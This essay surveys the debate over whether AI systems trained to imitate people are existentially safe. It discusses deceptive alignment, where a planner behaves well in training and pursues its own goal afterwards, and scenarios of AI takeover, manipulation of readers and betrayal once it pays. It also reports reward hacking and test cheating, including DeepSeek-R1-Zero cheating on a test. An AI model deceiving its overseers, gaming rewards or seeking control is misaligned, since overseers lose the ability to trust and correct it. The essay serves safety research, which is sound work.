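Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that did both would be easy to distinguish from a person, so it would be a very poor imitator. Imitators are trained to be indistinguishable from people, so Cohen and Hutter think anyone who expects a catastrophe must explain carefully how that training would fail.

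This is a narrow claim. People lie, steal and start wars, and a faithful imitator might do the same. A company could also run millions of fast copies of an imitator, and there is no historical evidence of what a person would do with that many copies of themselves.

One of the six objections Cohen and Hutter answer comes from David Krueger, who suggested that an imitator might learn "achieve the goal as well as possible" instead of "achieve it as a person would", because the first rule is simpler. Cohen and Hutter reply that the simpler rule does not fit the data, because perfect planning would sometimes mean taking over the world to make sure of success, which no demonstrator has done. A rule that copied people in most situations and planned perfectly in a few might fit, but it would no longer be simple.

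Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that treats its own output as the beginning of a story about an AI that conquers the world and then continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that the system would be imitating a human author, who can describe a conquest but cannot write a plan that would achieve one.

### A planner inside the imitator

Other objections are about a planner that might develop inside an imitator. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued that a system able to imitate a person making plans must itself be able to plan.

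Cohen and Hutter reply that this ability need not give the system goals of its own. Suppose the system has to predict what someone who wants to manufacture computers will type next. A planning routine inside it might work out which emails to send and which payments to make. That plan is only an intermediate result in memory, and the argument they are answering gives no reason why the system would carry it out. To plan for itself, the routine would need a different goal and different available actions, neither of which would help it predict the person.

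In 2019, Evan Hubinger and others described a more troubling possibility called deceptive alignment. A planner with its own goal might behave well during training so that training would leave it unchanged, then pursue the goal once people started using the system. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples involved RL agents, and give two reasons to doubt that this would happen in an imitator.

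One reply is that the planner would have to believe its choices affect a world that continues after training. During training, its output affects only the current calculation and the adjustment that follows, so learning about later effects would not improve its predictions. This reply is weaker for a language model, which can learn from its training text how developers train and use AI.

The other argument is that training would tend to remove the deceptive planner. To imitate well, the network must already contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the planner's only useful job would be to approve that part's answer every time. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually put the planner's share of the network to better use. Cohen and Hutter say this argument is not conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's design.

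Their conclusion also does not extend to reward training that starts from an imitator. They contrast imitators with RL agents that plan over the long term, which they consider a serious extinction risk. Cohen and colleagues later proved that, even with a penalty for departing from a learned imitator, a system can still behave in ways no person would. As a remedy, they propose the imitator that asks for help, which follows the stricter rule "Don't do anything I might never do".

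### Predicting people can take more than human ability

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that learning to predict human text can require more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page contains the line "8,633, 89, 97". Its author chose two prime numbers, multiplied them and wrote the product first. To predict the last two numbers from the first, a model has to factor 8,633, which is harder than multiplying 89 by 97. Scientists can report an experiment's result after seeing it, but a model has to predict the result from the earlier part of the paper. People may also spend days writing a text that a model has to predict one word at a time, with little computation for each word.

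Critics commenting on the essay replied that a demanding training task does not show what a real network will learn from it. This objection does not refute Yudkowsky's narrower point, because better predictions still improve a model's training score after it passes human ability.

That does not refute Cohen and Hutter, because their argument concerns what an imitator does, which may be less than it can do. Yudkowsky himself compares a predictor to an actress who knows someone so well that she can guess their mistakes. When she plays that person, she makes those mistakes deliberately, without being as error-prone herself. Likewise, a system that samples from accurate predictions of people will make their mistakes as often as they do, however capable it is.

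But Yudkowsky's argument weakens two assumptions that make imitation seem safe. Internet text contains measurements and the output of computer programs as well as records of human actions, so a model that predicts it well could write things that no person could produce on the spot. Yudkowsky also thinks that predicting text is so different from what people do that a system trained on it would probably not think like them. If so, it could match people on familiar text and still behave unlike them in new situations. Later reward training might then draw on abilities that imitation had left unused.

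### Asking a predictor for work nobody has done

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose using this difference between prediction and imitation. They see no reason to expect a pure imitator to surpass the people it copies. But a predictor could describe what would probably appear in a situation that has never occurred, such as the research experts might publish after ten more years of work. Its output could be better than anything in its training data, though some conceivable group of people could still have produced it.

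A more specific description of the situation can change what a model attempts. When the team gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution existed. When they presented the title as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety organisation, the model wrote as though the report contained a solution, but it didn't produce one.

Asking a model for much better work creates a new danger, because a good prediction depends on who could have produced that work. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably the work of exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly the work of a computer by 2022. Similarly, a request for research beyond human ability may lead a model to predict what an AI would write, possibly a hostile one trying to manipulate its readers.

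A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a hostile superhuman AI already existing, and assumes that such an AI would certainly publish the requested result. If people would otherwise produce the result with a probability of one in 10,000, the model assigns a probability of about 1% to the result having come from the hostile AI. If the request is harder and the probability that people would produce the result is only one in ten million, that 1% rises to about 91%.

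Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise against asking for more than a model can deliver, and think the method becomes unsafe beyond what any human society could produce. Predictions can also influence events. For example, a forecast that a share price will fall can make people sell, which lowers the price. A model that learned to make its predictions accurate by influencing events might steer the world towards outcomes that are easy to predict.

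Text written by AI is a problem for Cohen and Hutter's argument too, which assumes that the system learned from human actions. The fact that no human has taken over the world is less reassuring about a model that has also learned to predict how other AI systems behave.

### Can imitation lead to superhuman ability?

Byrnes agrees with Cohen and Hutter that imitation makes today's language models safer. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that when a base model learns what people usually write, it also learns to write it, and picks up much of their ordinary decency along the way. He illustrates how much a model owes to this stage with rough guesses about its chance of proving a difficult theorem:

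| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before training | 1 in 10⁵⁰ |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI preferences | 1% |
| After RL with verifiable rewards | 30% |

On these figures, predicting text multiplies the chance of success by 10⁴⁷, and all later training multiplies it by 300. Counted in tenfold steps, imitation provides about 95% of the improvement. But these figures do not make RL unimportant, because the later training raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to almost 1 in 3.

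They also do not show that the model stays as well-meaning as the people it imitated. Byrnes argues that training on preferences cannot distinguish a reliably kind model from one that is kind only until it can gain by betrayal, because both earn the same approval. Training on task success may then favour the second kind, because it rewards any method the checker accepts.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that imitation cannot produce artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People developed writing, science and industry over a comparable time without outside instruction. To do the same, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that only a test of what works could guide them for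 so long, and that the influence of their human training data would gradually fade. The models would either stop making progress or become planners that use whatever means succeed. He expects such planners to be ruthless unless someone finds a reward that makes them care about people.

A commenter on the essay objected that a perfect imitator of people would also invent new things, because people do. If models stopped making progress, the commenter argued, that would show that they imitated people poorly, not that imitation itself is limited. The commenter added that people keep ideas that work without all becoming ruthless. Byrnes replied that a language model can copy what someone knew before and after a month of study, but not the general process by which that person learned something absent from the model's training data.

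The mathematical discoveries of 2026 count against any claim that language models must stay close to known human results, though it is unknown how much imitation contributed to those discoveries.

### Ordinary goals by unusual means

A middle position is that people can often judge a result even if they could not have foreseen the steps. A chess player can see that a program has won without understanding why it gave up a rook, and doctors could confirm that a treatment had eliminated malaria even if they could not have invented it. Unusual methods might then be acceptable for ordinary goals. A system limited to steps a person might take would lose much of its value.

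Judging unusual methods by their results works in chess because the final position contains everything that matters. A malaria treatment might cure patients within weeks and harm their children years later. The tokamak policy kept the plasma stable, as the physicists wanted, but also strained the machine. Accepting unusual methods therefore requires checking for side effects before the harm is irreversible. Defenders of imitation add that if people can judge results in a new situation, they can often judge what behaviour is normal there too.

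### Less RL, or a more complete reward?

If reward training causes the danger, developers could simply use less of it. Some researchers reply that "RL" covers too many methods for its amount to be a good measure of risk. In principle, RL can even perform exactly the same updates as behaviour cloning. Suppose the expert's recorded action is a*, and the policy π receives a reward of 1/π(a*) for choosing it and nothing for any other action. Treating the size of the reward as fixed during each update, the average RL update is

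π(a*) × [1/π(a*)] × ∇log π(a*) = ∇log π(a*)

where ∇ denotes the direction in which training should change the network's settings. The right-hand side is the update used in behaviour cloning. Imitation, conversely, can reproduce the faults of RL if the demonstrator is itself a reward-trained system, as in IBM Research's experiments.

On this view, the danger depends mainly on how many different behaviours would earn a high reward. A simulated robot rewarded for matching recordings of people walking will score well only if it walks like a human. One rewarded for reaching a distant point might instead exploit an error in the simulated physics to launch itself there. The same RL algorithm could be used to train both robots, but far more behaviours would earn the second reward.

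The amount of RL still partly indicates risk, because developers often choose RL when they can recognise success but cannot describe the steps to reach it. Very incomplete rewards are often hard to learn from, but this difficulty gives less protection as base models become more capable.

Using less RL can have drawbacks. Developers might need a more capable base model to get the same useful work, and someone else could later add the RL they had avoided. It may be more practical to avoid particular kinds of reward, especially those that a system can obtain by tampering or that favour strategies nobody understands.

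### The disagreements that evidence could narrow

Silver and Sutton's claim that human data limits ability has its best support in Go, where AlphaGo Zero surpassed programs that had started from human games. Trial alone failed in StarCraft, which is a reason not to discard human data altogether. Chess programs that outplayed the players they imitated show that the limit is not simply the level of the best demonstrator. None of these results establishes how far imitation could go with better data or a way to keep learning.

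The recorded failures mostly support Silver and Sutton's view that people could correct a bad reward in time. Researchers noticed the circling boat and the strained tokamak, and could change the training. But Byrnes's argument depends on a system that can anticipate the correction and plan around it, which neither of these systems could do. Repairs can fail even without such planning, as when KataGo kept losing to new versions of the same attack after its developers had tried to fix the weakness.

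Cohen and Hutter assume that advanced imitators will copy people well, which looks doubtful in unfamiliar situations. Go networks trained only on human games misjudged positions that a beginner can handle, and a driving system trained by imitation can learn to brake only when the brake light is already on. But these failures came from a lack of competence, and taking over the world would require a great deal of it. An imitator could therefore be less reliable than Cohen and Hutter assume without posing a takeover threat.

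Evidence is mixed on whether RL makes models behave less like humans. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL changed models less than fine-tuning on demonstrations did, but the teacher rewarded for positive replies learned to say nothing. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes cheated in a test where Claude Opus 4.5, also trained partly by RL, never cheated. These differences fit the view that the details of the reward matter more than the amount of RL, but the two models also differed in many other ways. A better test would start from one base model and vary the amount of RL and the completeness of the reward separately.
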